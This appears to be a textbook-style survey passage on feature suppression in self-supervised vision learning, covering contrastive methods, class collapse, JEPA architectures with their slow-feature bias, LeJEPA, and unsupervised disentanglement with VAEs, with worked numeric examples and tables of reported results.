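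In the model, an image has a class feature (cat or dog), a subclass feature (fluffy or not) and one of several irrelevant features, such as a grass background. There are $K$ features in total, and both views share all of them. The theorem ranks the features' variances across the data set together with a constant entry of 1. If the code has $p \le K$ dimensions and the class feature's variance is not among the $p$ largest entries, the encoder with the smallest weights ignores the class completely, even though another encoder with equally low loss keeps it.

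For example, suppose the variances are 0.9 for grass, 0.8 for fluffiness, 0.5 for class and 0.3 for another background. A three-dimensional code keeps the constant, grass and fluffiness, and a fourth dimension adds the class. Features with higher variance come first because the loss pushes every coordinate toward the same size, and a feature with lower variance needs larger weights to reach it. Producing a coordinate of size 1 from a feature with variance $v$ takes a squared weight of $1/v$, which is about 1.1 for grass and 2 for class.

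Principal component analysis keeps features in this order. Luthra and colleagues found that a related criterion keeps the patterns that are most stable between views. Here every feature is equally stable, so variance determines which ones are kept.

To test the remedy that the theorem suggests, Xue and colleagues trained networks of different widths on CIFAR-100 with one random bit added. CIFAR-100 has 100 categories in 20 groups. With the narrowest network, a linear probe identified the category of 11.7% of images and the group of 23.5%. With a network 32 times as wide, the figures were 38.5% and 57.4%. A wider network has a longer code but also more capacity in every layer, so the longer code may account for only part of the gain.

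A longer code doesn't always help. In a second theorem, every image has its own irrelevant feature, and the alterations slightly disturb the class but leave that feature intact. The encoder with the smallest weights then ignores the class, however long its code is. Longer codes also didn't solve the problem on MNIST with 15 random bits. The remaining option is an alteration that disturbs the irrelevant feature.

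Both theorems concern the smallest weights, and nobody has proved that gradient descent finds them under this loss. But in Xue and colleagues' simulations, gradient descent lost the class feature at the point the theorem predicts.

### Class collapse

Labels can protect a factor from suppression. In supervised contrastive learning, all images with the same label count as positives for each other, so whatever the label depends on becomes highly salient. But the loss also encourages class collapse, in which the encoder gives every image of a dog the same code. If a later task needs the breed, the representation may no longer contain it.

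Xue and colleagues show that a low loss guarantees collapse only for the training images. Some encoders that minimize the loss can still separate the subclasses of new images, but the one with the smallest weights can't. They also found that a network can learn to distinguish subclasses and then lose that ability during training. When they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with only the 20 group labels, its accuracy on the 100 categories rose for about 200 epochs and then fell, while its accuracy on the groups never fell.

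Combining the supervised and unsupervised losses reduced the damage. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the 100 categories rose from 26.1% with the supervised loss alone to 41.4% with both. With one random bit added to the images, the results were:

| Training loss | 20 groups | 100 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | 52.3% | 34.1% |
| Supervised | 61.1% | 28.1% |
| Both | 63.9% | 35.7% |

Combining the losses worked better than any single loss on both tasks, so the labels did not hurt performance in this test. That result depends on the weighting, which gave 80% to the supervised loss.

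### Remedies and their costs

Most work on suppression keeps the data set fixed and changes the loss or the choice of negatives, as *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) notes. In *Learning the Unlearned*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024) propose training in stages. They train an ordinary contrastive encoder and cluster its codes, then train a new encoder whose negatives come only from the same cluster as the image. If the clusters correspond to colours, all negatives have the same colour as the image, so the new encoder must use another feature to tell them apart. After the last stage, they concatenate the codes of all the encoders to keep what the earlier ones learned.

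Each stage divides the data further, which limits the number of stages. With 50,000 images, batches of 256 and five clusters per stage, three stages leave about 400 images in each final group. A fourth would leave about 80, too few to fill a batch.

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with SimCLR and earlier remedies. Feature dropout alters the input image to destroy the features that the encoder is using, and a temperature schedule varies $\tau$ during training. The test sets include Trifeature, photographs of celebrities, and images that stack a CIFAR-10 photograph and an MNIST digit as separate channels. Some of the probe accuracies were:

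| Method | Shape | Texture | Smiling | CIFAR-10 photograph | MNIST digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 81% | 99% | 75% | 29% | 98% |
| Implicit feature modification | 99% | 99% | 70% | 11% | 99% |
| Temperature schedule | 93% | 100% | 65% | 9% | 99% |
| Feature dropout | 75% | 73% | 89% | 78% | 86% |
| Three stages | 100% | 100% | 79% | 87% | 99% |

Implicit feature modification raised accuracy on shape by 18 points, but accuracy on the photographs fell to about the level of guessing. Feature dropout restored accuracy on the photographs and was best at detecting smiles, but it lowered accuracy by 12 points on digits and 26 on texture. The temperature schedule improved accuracy on shape but made smiles harder to detect.

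Only the staged method matched or beat SimCLR on every feature. It also had three encoders, a code three times as long as its rivals' codes, and three times as much training as every rival except the temperature schedule. A single later-stage encoder can lose one feature while learning another. In a longer run with two clusters per stage, the photographs remained suppressed until the fifth stage, when the encoder suddenly learned them and became worse at digits. Joining the codes doesn't always prevent such losses. With CLIP, an encoder trained on images and captions, average accuracy on a set of difficult image pairs rose from 20.0% to 32.6%, but accuracy on which way an object faces fell from 26.7% to 6.7%.

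Two recent proposals replace the contrastive loss. *Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem* (2025) traces suppression to the part of the loss that spreads codes apart. It recommends unbalanced optimal transport, which matches two distributions but allows some points to go partly unmatched.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, instead maximise

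$$\mathrm{tr}\big((\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \Sigma_B\big),$$

where $\Sigma_W$ measures how much codes vary between views of one image, $\Sigma_B$ measures how much they vary between images, and $\lambda$ keeps the inverse stable. If the features lie along separate directions, the score adds up one ratio for each. A second feature therefore adds to the score even if the first already identifies every image. However, training uses the logarithm of the score, which weakens this advantage when one ratio is very large. Adding a ratio of 4 to one of 9 raises the logarithm by 0.37, while adding it to one of 900 raises it by 0.004.

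In a simulation with two informative coordinates and 16 noisy ones, a classifier reached 85.3% accuracy on these codes and 58.0% on SimCLR's. Wu and colleagues report a single run. They also trained encoders on images of white blood cells, fine-tuned them on data from 82 leukaemia patients and tested whether the encoders could identify one leukaemia subtype in 24 other patients. Their encoder classified 18 of the 24 correctly, the best rival 17 and SimCLR 16. These differences are too small to show that their encoder is better.

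Another option is to change the pairs instead of the loss, especially where no alteration removes the competing feature. *CytoNet* (2025) trains an encoder for microscope images of the human cerebral cortex using where in the brain each image comes from. It compares this encoder with SimCLR trained on altered views, and retrieves SimCLR's three most similar images for each of four random samples. The matches mostly had similar-looking tissue and blood vessels, and often came from a different brain area. This illustrates the problem, since the encoder was supposed to distinguish brain areas, but four samples are too few to show how common it is.

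## Predicting features instead of pixels

A contrastive encoder learns by telling images apart, so the choice of comparisons affects which features it keeps. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, usually needs no such comparisons. During training, part of the input is hidden, and the network predicts the representation of the hidden part from the representation of the rest. The network doesn't have to reconstruct the pixels, so the encoder should be able to leave out unpredictable details.

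### One training step

The version for images is called I-JEPA. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, describe its parts and use these settings:

1. Choose four target blocks, each covering 15% to 20% of the image, and a context block covering at least 85%. Remove from the context whatever overlaps the targets.
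2. The context encoder $f_x$ computes a vector for each patch that remains in the context $x$.
3. The target encoder $f_y$ computes a vector for each patch in the target blocks $y$.
4. The predictor $g$ receives the context vectors and placeholders $z$ that mark the positions of the missing patches. It outputs a predicted vector for each one.
5. Training adjusts the context encoder and the predictor to bring the predicted vectors closer to the actual ones.

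The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert g(f_x(x), z) - \mathrm{sg}(f_y(y)) \big\rVert^2,$$

where sg, the stop-gradient, means that training treats the target vectors as fixed numbers. The target encoder's weights are a moving average of the context encoder's. At first each step moves them 0.4% of the way towards the context encoder's current weights, and this share falls to zero by the end of training.

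A masked autoencoder also predicts hidden patches, but its targets are pixels, which stay fixed during training. In a JEPA, the network produces the targets, so training can lower the loss by improving the predictions or by making the targets easier to predict.

### Collapse

Constant targets are the easiest to predict. If both encoders output the same vector for every patch of every image, the predictor can reach zero loss by repeating that vector. In a milder form of this failure, called dimensional collapse, the vectors vary along only a few directions.

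Contrastive methods prevent collapse with negative examples. The stop-gradient and the slowly changing target encoder instead keep training from directly pulling the targets towards the predictions. These devices make collapse unlikely but don't rule it out, because a constant encoder still has a loss of zero.

Another approach adds a penalty. Terver, Balestriero and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, implement one called VICReg, whose variance term for a code with $D$ coordinates is

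$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{var}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D} \max\Big(0,\; \gamma - \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z_j) + \epsilon}\Big).$$

The target $\gamma$ is usually 1, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. A coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.2 across the batch adds 0.8 to the sum, while one with a standard deviation of 1 or more adds nothing. A covariance term penalises coordinates that vary together, which keeps the code from repeating the same information in every coordinate.

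*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) compares designing such safeguards to a game of Whac-A-Mole. These safeguards all make the codes differ between inputs, but none specifies which differences the codes should record.

### Leaves behind a car

The survey *World Models* (2026) describes a JEPA as learning which aspects of the future are "predictable and relevant". The JEPA's loss measures predictability but not relevance.

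Suppose a camera films a car driving past a tree, and the code for each frame can hold one number. The leaves contribute a variance of 9 to the pixels and the car's position contributes 1. Between one frame and the next, the leaves have a correlation of 0.5 and the car 0.95. What the code should store depends on the training task:

| Training task | Leaves | Car | What the code keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
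| Rebuild the current frame (error removed) | 9 | 1 | Leaves |
| Predict the next frame's pixels (error removed) | 2.25 | 0.90 | Leaves |
| Predict the next frame's code (error left) | 0.75 | 0.10 | Car |

In pixel prediction, storing a feature with variance $v$ and correlation $\rho$ reduces the squared error by $\rho^2 v$. In feature prediction, if a penalty holds the code's variance at 1 whichever feature it stores, the remaining error is $1 - \rho^2$, which doesn't depend on how many pixels the feature changes.

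The example also shows that feature prediction has the advantage when a nuisance is large and partly predictable, so the usual argument against pixels is too simple. If the leaves moved completely at random, storing them would not help predict the next frame's pixels either, and the pixel predictor would keep the car. It keeps the leaves instead only when their correlation is above about 0.32.

Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, found a similar preference in a JEPA that relies on the stop-gradient alone. They analysed encoders made of $L$ linear layers. For each feature, $\lambda$ is the covariance between its values in the context and the target, and the regression coefficient $\rho$ is $\lambda$ divided by the feature's variance in the context. In the example, $\lambda$ is 4.5 for the leaves and 0.95 for the car, and $\rho$ equals the correlation.

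They proved that a feature's strength in the encoder settles at $\rho^L$ in a JEPA and at $\rho^{L/(L+1)}$ under pixel prediction. With four layers, the JEPA represents the car at strength 0.81 and the leaves at 0.06. Pixel prediction gives 0.96 and 0.57, so it suppresses the leaves much less.

The order of learning differs too. Pixel prediction learns high-covariance features first. Covariance also matters in a JEPA, but when two features have the same covariance, the JEPA learns the one with the higher regression coefficient sooner, especially if the encoder is deep. In one simulation, where the features with the highest covariance had the lowest regression coefficients, the JEPA learned the features in the opposite order from pixel prediction.

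The proofs assume uncorrelated features and special starting weights, although the simulation used ordinary random ones. The proofs also show that as depth grows, $\rho^L$ shrinks fastest for the least predictable features, until only the most predictable one remains. Even a useful feature would fade as the leaves do if its regression coefficient were 0.5.

### When each method recovers the useful features

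Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, compared the two approaches in another linear model, which covers joint embedding in general. Each input has a few useful components, and the rest are random noise. Training adds more noise to the inputs, part of which imitates the noise already there. The strength of this part is $\alpha$, and at $\alpha = 1$ it adds as much noise as the input already had.

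Both approaches rank components using each one's variance in the data, $v$, and the variance that the alterations add to it, $a$. Reconstruction ranks them by $v^2/(v+a)$, the error that storing a component removes. Joint embedding ranks them by $v/(v+a)$, the share of a component's variance that is stable between views. With unlimited data, each method recovers the useful components if and only if they all rank above every nuisance component.

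Take one useful component with variance 1, to which the alterations add another 1, and one nuisance that they disturb only through $\alpha$:

| Variance of the nuisance | Reconstruction succeeds if | Joint embedding succeeds if |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | always | α > 1 |
| 9 | α > 4.1 | α > 1 |

When the nuisance is weak, reconstruction handles it without any help, while joint embedding needs an alteration that disturbs it. When the nuisance is as strong as the useful component, joint embedding needs much less help than reconstruction. With either method, more data can't replace a suitable alteration. In supervised learning, however, a model learns to ignore the noise if it sees enough examples with the same label and different noise.

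Van Assel and colleagues confirmed these predictions with linear models on handwritten digits and other data. They then added corruptions to ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, and trained linear probes on three deep encoders. DINO and BYOL use joint embedding. The probes' accuracy at the mildest and strongest levels of corruption was:

| Corruption | Masked autoencoder | DINO | BYOL |
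|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 64.9% to 46.8% | 68.7% to 60.2% | 66.7% to 58.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 61.6% to 44.8% | 67.6% to 59.0% | 67.2% to 56.4% |
| Zoom blur | 64.1% to 51.3% | 69.4% to 64.9% | 70.1% to 63.8% |

On average, the masked autoencoder lost 25.1% of its initial accuracy, DINO 10.5% and BYOL 12.4%. The masked autoencoder's larger loss agrees with the theory, but pixelation and blur remove detail instead of adding an irrelevant component, so only the Gaussian noise closely matches the theoretical model. Linear probes also tend to understate what masked autoencoders have learned, and BYOL used a different kind of network from the other two.

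### A moving dot on a fixed background

In video, one frame can serve as the context and the next as the target, so the passage of time replaces an alteration. Leaves change between frames, but a wall or a stain on the lens does not. In Littwin and colleagues' formula, a perfectly constant background has $\rho = 1$, so no amount of depth suppresses it.

Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, tested this with a dot moving around a square. Each sequence had 17 images of 28 by 28 pixels, and the network received the dot's displacement at every step. They put either random noise or a CIFAR-10 photograph behind the dot. The background either changed with every frame or changed only between sequences.

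The experiment compared JEPAs, trained with a VICReg penalty or a contrastive loss, with a model that reconstructed pixels. A linear probe was used to measure how well the dot's position could be recovered from the predicted codes. When the background changed, the JEPAs tracked the dot well and, unlike the reconstruction model, needed no new settings as the noise grew stronger. When the background was fixed, the JEPAs failed to track the dot, even after a search over 100 settings for each condition. The reconstruction model tracked it until the background's brightest pixel was about one and a half times as bright as the dot's.

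An encoder that copies background noise and ignores the dot can satisfy every part of the VICReg loss. The noise is the same in the next frame, so the prediction error is zero. The noise differs between sequences, so each coordinate has enough variance. Noise pixels are uncorrelated with each other, so the covariance penalty is zero. The dot's position is also predictable from the displacements, but it supplies only two independent numbers for a code of 512 coordinates. The noise supplies 784, which probably makes it an easier way to fill the code.

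In a further experiment, each image contained three dots in separate colour channels. One moved by known displacements, another by unknown ones, and a third stayed still. The table gives the probe's typical error, in units of the square's side:

| Method | Known displacements | Unknown displacements | Stationary |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| JEPA with contrastive loss | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
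| Pixel reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Training on the positions | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| Untrained network | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |

For the dot with known displacements, the VICReg version did worse than an untrained network. The contrastive version had the same error for both moving dots, and that error was close to the best result in the table for the unpredictable dot. The contrastive version may therefore have recorded roughly where each dot started without using the displacements.

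Sobal and colleagues warn that these are toy data, but suggest that a model trained on dashcam videos might learn cloud patterns instead of the behaviour of traffic. *H-JEPA* (2026) notes that their argument proves only that an encoder that copies the background can reach zero loss, not that training tends to produce one, and offers a stronger analysis. That analysis still doesn't distinguish a background from a distractor that moves predictably, such as a clock or a fan. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) returns to the dot test and also uses experimental data. The standard contrastive loss failed in both architectures it examined, and the paper traces the failure to a focus on slow features that is common to many predictive methods.

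Inverse dynamics, which did well on the controllable dot, infers the action from two consecutive codes, much as Islam and Huber's method does. A fixed background can't help infer the action. Terver and colleagues added an inverse dynamics term to a JEPA that plans routes between two rooms, where the position of the wall varies. The planner succeeded 97% of the time with the term and 1% without it. However, codes trained with inverse dynamics alone lost the stationary dot, and a robot may need to represent stationary obstacles too.

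### What LeJEPA proves

Balestriero and LeCun argue that when the later task is unknown, the codes should follow an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every direction.

Balestriero and LeCun compare how linear probes perform on codes that contain the same features and have the same total variance, but spread it differently. Suppose a code has two uncorrelated features with variances 1.9 and 0.1. Probes usually penalize large weights, which shrinks the prediction of a feature with variance $v$ to $v/(v+\lambda)$ of its correct size, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, the probe recovers 66% of the strong feature and 9% of the weak one. If both variances are 1, it recovers 50% of each. The unequal code is better for a task that needs the strong feature, but much worse for one that needs the weak feature. Balestriero and LeCun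 prove that whenever the variances are unequal, there is a task for which the code is worse than one with equal variances.

They also prove that, without a penalty, unequal variances make the probe's weights less stable from one training sample to another. But such a probe can undo any rescaling of the features and make the same predictions, which limits the importance of this result. For nonlinear probes based on nearby examples, they prove that the isotropic Gaussian is the only distribution that minimises a measure of average bias, for a fixed total variance and under some regularity conditions.

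LeJEPA enforces this distribution with a penalty called SIGReg, which projects the codes onto random directions and tests whether the values along each one follow a standard Gaussian. If they do in every direction, the full distribution of codes must be an isotropic Gaussian. LeJEPA needs neither a stop-gradient nor a separate target encoder.

LeJEPA's theory specifies how a code's features should be distributed, but not which features the code should contain. For example, if the background noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the encoder that copies it produces perfectly isotropic Gaussian codes and has zero prediction error. It therefore meets both of LeJEPA's requirements without recording the dot. *H-JEPA* uses SIGReg but adds an inverse-dynamics term to prevent this outcome.

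For photographs, researchers usually choose views that share the object's class, and LeJEPA works well. A linear probe on a large vision transformer trained with LeJEPA on ImageNet reached 79% accuracy. Balestriero and LeCun found that a lower training loss strongly predicted higher probe accuracy on ImageNet. That relationship can't hold for every task, since Robinson and colleagues found that contrastive encoders with a lower loss made more errors on shape.

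SIGReg's clearest practical benefit may be that it is easier to tune than VICReg, although a poor setting could still ruin either method. When Terver and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10, the best accuracy was 91.0% with SIGReg and 90.1% with VICReg, but the average over all the settings they tried was 89.2% with SIGReg and 84.9% with VICReg.

The Gaussian target has also drawn criticism, again over the shape of the cloud. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) report that the trained codes don't reach the target in practice. They argue that bringing views together links a code's length to its direction, whereas the two are independent in an isotropic Gaussian. Their replacement constrains length and direction separately and matched LeJEPA's ImageNet accuracy in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data.

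### Video, robots and larger encoders

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) is the largest test of feature prediction on video in this line of work. Its encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting the features of hidden regions in space and time. According to *World Models*, it classified 77.3% of clips correctly on Something-Something v2, a benchmark of motion understanding. When given five guesses at the next action in kitchen videos, it reached a recall of 39.7%.

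The researchers then trained an action-conditioned version, V-JEPA 2-AC, on 62 hours of robot video without labels for the task. Given images of intermediate goals, it planned how robot arms should grasp and move objects in new environments. The planner works entirely with the encoder's features, so it can't use information about an object that the encoder left out.

These results show that feature prediction doesn't always discard motion in favour of the background. The natural-video setting differs from the dot test in many ways, including moving cameras and the prediction of many separate regions. However, the scores don't isolate the effect of a fixed nuisance or a small object, so they don't show how much of the weakness remains at this scale.

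For still images, Seitzer, Oquab and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning*, explicitly assume that each view alone contains enough information for the later task, so everything the task needs is common to all views. They acknowledge that whether this holds depends on the views and the task. Their method, JEM, compares matching patches in overlapping crops and penalizes a subtler form of collapse, in which every patch records the same fact about the whole image.

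JEM gives local detail more salience than a single code for each image would. Trained on a twelfth as much data, a 7-billion-parameter JEM model outperformed DINOv3 on panoptic segmentation, which requires labelling every pixel and separating individual objects. JEM still recolours its views during training, so exact colour has little salience, as in DINOv2.

### More than one plausible target

The context often leaves several possibilities open. In an example from Giakoumoglou and colleagues, a street scene shows a pavement, a parked car and open sky, and the hidden region could contain a fire hydrant, a pedestrian or a traffic signal. Huang (2026) points out in *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* that squared error makes a predictor average the possible targets, as it did with the ears of generated heads.

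Averaging also affects which factors a representation keeps. If a target feature is equally likely to be −1 or +1, the best single prediction is 0 and the squared error is 1. An encoder can avoid that error by not distinguishing the two cases, even when the difference matters, such as that between a pedestrian and a fire hydrant.

Huang's alternative models the joint probability of the context and target features, with a mixture of several Gaussians where there are several possible answers. Giakoumoglou and colleagues instead give the predictor a random variable $z$ that can carry information about the hidden content. During training, one network infers $z$ from both the context and the target, while another learns to guess its distribution from the context alone. The loss is

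$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathrm{sg}(s_y) - g(s_x, z) \rVert^2 + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid s_x, s_y)\,\Vert\, p(z \mid s_x)\big),$$

where $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the context and target features. The last term charges for any information in $z$ that the context doesn't supply, which stops the predictor from simply copying the answer.

In the example with −1 and +1, giving the predictor the correct value takes one bit, which adds a penalty of at least $0.69\beta$. This can lower the total loss only if $\beta$ is below about 1.44. A small $\beta$ reduces the penalty for keeping unpredictable features, but it does so for both leaves and pedestrians.

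Giakoumoglou and colleagues report better representations than I-JEPA's with the same architecture and training schedule, though their main comparisons use a single run. Their model also produces varied predictions for a hidden region, and its uncertainty estimates are higher where its errors are larger.

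## Separating every factor without labels, then with a few

The training criteria described so far all favour some factors over others. The textbook's brute-force answer is to keep every factor and give each its own coordinate. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to test six methods that try to do this without labels. They also proved that no such method can work on all data.

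### Variational autoencoders

All six methods build on the variational autoencoder (VAE). For each coordinate of the code, its encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation. During training, the VAE draws a random number from that normal distribution and passes it to the decoder. After training, researchers usually take the means as the representation. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(x \mid z)\big] + \beta \sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_j \mid x)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\big),$$

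where the first term is the reconstruction loss and β is 1 in the original version. The second term charges each coordinate for differing from a standard normal distribution. For a mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the charge is $\tfrac12(m^2 + s^2 - 1 - \ln s^2)$. A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image costs nothing, but it contains only noise. Recording a factor with a noise level of 0.1 costs about 2.3 on average.

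A factor therefore gets a coordinate only if it reduces the reconstruction loss by more than the coordinate adds to the β-weighted KL penalty. In a linear VAE whose reconstruction loss is half the squared error, a pattern of pixel changes with variance $v$ gets a coordinate only if $v$ is greater than β. Noise then makes up a fraction β/$v$ of the coordinate's variance. For example, if one pattern has variance 9 and another has variance 1.5, both get a coordinate at β = 1, with 11% and 67% noise. At β = 4, the stronger pattern's coordinate is 44% noise and the weaker pattern has no coordinate.

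The β-VAE sets β above 1 to encourage disentanglement, so it can lose a weak factor in the attempt. AnnealedVAE starts with a tight limit on the code and relaxes it during training, so that the encoder can learn one factor at a time. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise the total correlation,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\Vert\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big),$$

which measures how far the coordinates are from being independent across the data set. For two normally distributed coordinates with a correlation of 0.9 it is 0.83, and for independent ones it is 0. The two versions of DIP-VAE penalise covariances between coordinates. All these penalties rest on the hope that independent causes will end up in separate coordinates if the coordinates are independent.

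*Relevance Factor VAE* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2019) also learns which coordinates are "relevant" and which are "nuisance". In its example settings, it multiplies the penalty by 0.1 for relevant coordinates and by 10 for nuisance ones. But a coordinate counts as a nuisance only if it does not depend on the image, so one that encodes a lamp would count as relevant even if the lamp mattered to no later task. The method can therefore find unused coordinates but can't tell which factors a task will need.

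### Two lamps with dimmers

Suppose that the two lamps on the kitchen worktop have dimmers. Their settings $L$ and $R$ vary independently, and each follows a standard normal distribution, with 0 as the average setting. One can describe the same scenes by their overall brightness and the balance between the lamps:

$$s = \frac{L + R}{\sqrt2}, \qquad d = \frac{R - L}{\sqrt2}.$$

This rotates the axes by 45 degrees. Both $s$ and $d$ have variance 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. They are jointly normal, so zero covariance makes them independent, and the pair $(s, d)$ has the same distribution as $(L, R)$. Both codes therefore have a total correlation of 0, and a decoder can compute $L$ and $R$ from $s$ and $d$ to produce the same photograph.

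Turning the left lamp up by 1 raises $s$ by 0.71 and lowers $d$ by 0.71, so the second code mixes the lamps. But someone used to a stereo's volume and balance knobs could call brightness and balance the true factors, in which case the first code mixes them. We can't tell from the photographs which factors are the true ones, because each photograph is equally likely under both descriptions.

The theorem of Locatello and colleagues extends this to any two or more independent factors with a probability density. For any such factors $z$, infinitely many invertible functions $f$ give $f(z)$ the same distribution as $z$, while almost everywhere each coordinate of $f(z)$ depends on every factor. To construct one, they convert each factor to its percentile, convert the percentile to the corresponding value of a normal distribution, rotate, and undo the conversions. For example, if an object's horizontal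 and vertical positions are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a suitable 45-degree rotation in this construction turns the position (0.84, 0.50) into (0.76, 0.76). Moving the object sideways then changes both new coordinates.

The result holds even with infinite data, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) stress in a later summary, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

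The theorem doesn't rule out a method succeeding on particular data. For instance, if the observations are linear mixtures of independent, non-Gaussian factors, an older method, independent component analysis, can separate them. A network's architecture or loss may also happen to favour the true factors. Locatello and colleagues call such built-in preferences inductive biases and argue researchers should state them openly.

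VAEs have a bias of this kind, but it can favour the wrong factors. If the two lamps light much of the same area, a change in overall brightness alters the pixels more than a change in the balance between them. In the earlier example, where these patterns have variances of 9 and 1.5, the linear VAE's loss at β = 1 is 0.36 lower when its two coordinates encode brightness and balance than when they encode one lamp each. Training therefore favours the directions that principal component analysis would find, whether or not they match the objects in the scene. If the lamps lit separate areas of equal size, the two codes would have the same loss.

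### Losing a factor and mixing it with another

Because $f$ is invertible, the mixed code in the theorem still determines every factor. In the lamp example, $L = (s - d)/\sqrt2$, so a linear probe can recover the left lamp exactly, using two weights instead of one. A linear probe could fail on a complicated nonlinear mixture, but the code would still contain all the information.

The salience problem is mainly about losing information. A ten-bit code for a hundred switches loses most of the information about them, however well it separates the switches it keeps. The brute-force answer has to avoid both losing factors and mixing them together, and separating the remaining factors well is no evidence that the encoder kept the others.

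Mixing factors within coordinates can still make losing a coordinate worse. In the linear VAE with brightness and balance coordinates, a linear probe recovers 61% of the variance of each lamp's setting at β = 1. At β = 4 the balance coordinate disappears, and the probe recovers only 28% for each lamp. The code then records roughly how bright the worktop is, but not which lamp is responsible.

Locatello and colleagues found what looks like a lost factor when they checked their reconstructions. In one data set, a simple shape appears in front of a random patch of Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream*, and the reconstructions lost the shape. When the background was random noise instead, the reconstructions kept the shape and lost the noise. As with the ping-pong ball, a shape missing from the output doesn't prove that the code lacked it, but a patterned background contains much more for the code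 to record than noise does.

### Twelve thousand models

The study used seven data sets, mostly of synthetic images, each with a few known factors. Four were standard collections, and the other three altered one of them, dSprites, by adding random colours, a noisy background or the painting. Locatello and colleagues trained each method with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, always using a code of ten coordinates.

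They scored the models with six measures of disentanglement. One of these, the mutual information gap, takes the two coordinates that carry the most information about a factor and divides the difference between those amounts by the factor's entropy. If a factor has an entropy of 2 bits, and the two coordinates carry 1.8 and 0.2 bits about it, the gap is 0.8. The brightness and balance code for the lamps has a gap of 0 because both coordinates carry the same amount of information about each lamp.

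No method was consistently better than the rest. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. The shares varied widely around these averages. For one score, the method explained 89% of the variance on the *Scream* images but only 1% on images of cars. In many cases, a model with a poor setting outscored one with a good setting because of its seed.

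The penalties made the coordinates less correlated, but mostly in the noisy codes that the decoder receives. In the means, which serve as the representation, total correlation generally rose as the penalties became stronger, except in the version of DIP-VAE that directly penalises correlation in the means.

Such variation would matter less if researchers could recognise the good runs. Locatello and colleagues checked whether reconstruction error, the VAE loss or total correlation could identify them without labels, and found no reliable pattern. When they chose settings on one data set and used them on another, the settings did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 59.3% of trials if the same disentanglement score was used on both, and in 54.9% if the score changed too. Even with the same data set and score, the figure was only 80.7% when the random seed changed.

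The brute-force proposal was also supposed to reduce the number of labels needed for later tasks. To test this, the researchers trained classifiers to predict the factors from each code, then divided their accuracy with 100 labelled examples by their accuracy with 10,000. Codes with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. But on Shapes3D, a collection of simple 3D scenes, more disentangled codes seemed to help one type of classifier when it had only 100 examples.

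The ratio is a crude measure because it ignores overall accuracy. A code that gives 30% accuracy with 100 labels and 32% with 10,000 has a ratio of 0.94, while one that improves from 80% to 95% has a ratio of 0.84. Locatello and colleagues found that some models had high ratios on the *Scream* images because they did badly with any number of labels. Few of the models were well disentangled, so the experiment couldn't show how a reliably disentangled code would affect performance on later tasks.

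### A hundred labelled images

In the next study, *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) investigated how much supervision reliable results require. They trained more than 52,000 models on four of the data sets, with either 100 or 1,000 labelled images. For dSprites, 100 images are 0.01% of the collection. In the main experiments, each label gave the value of every factor.

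One use of the labels is to choose between trained models. The researchers trained groups of 36 VAEs without labels, scored them on the labelled images and kept the best. One of the scores, the mutual information gap, agreed well when computed on only 100 labelled images with most of the scores they later computed on 10,000 images.

The other way is to add the labels to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{VAE}} + \beta R_u + \gamma R_s,$$

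where $R_u$ is one of the penalties from the earlier study and $R_s$ measures how far each coordinate is from the labelled value of its assigned factor. With 100 labelled images, the researchers used 90 for training and 10 for choosing a model. They then compared the two uses of labels on randomly chosen data sets and disentanglement scores:

| Labels on 100 images | Share of trials in which training on them won |
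|---|---|
| Exact values of every factor | 70.5% |
| Values rounded to at most five levels | 64.8% |
| Each value with a 10% chance of being random | 67.5% |
| Only two factors labelled | 50.0% |

Rough labels were nearly as useful as exact ones, but labelling only two factors removed the advantage. Training on 1,000 images labelled this way won 62.6% of trials. Locatello and colleagues recommend labelling more factors roughly rather than fewer factors precisely.

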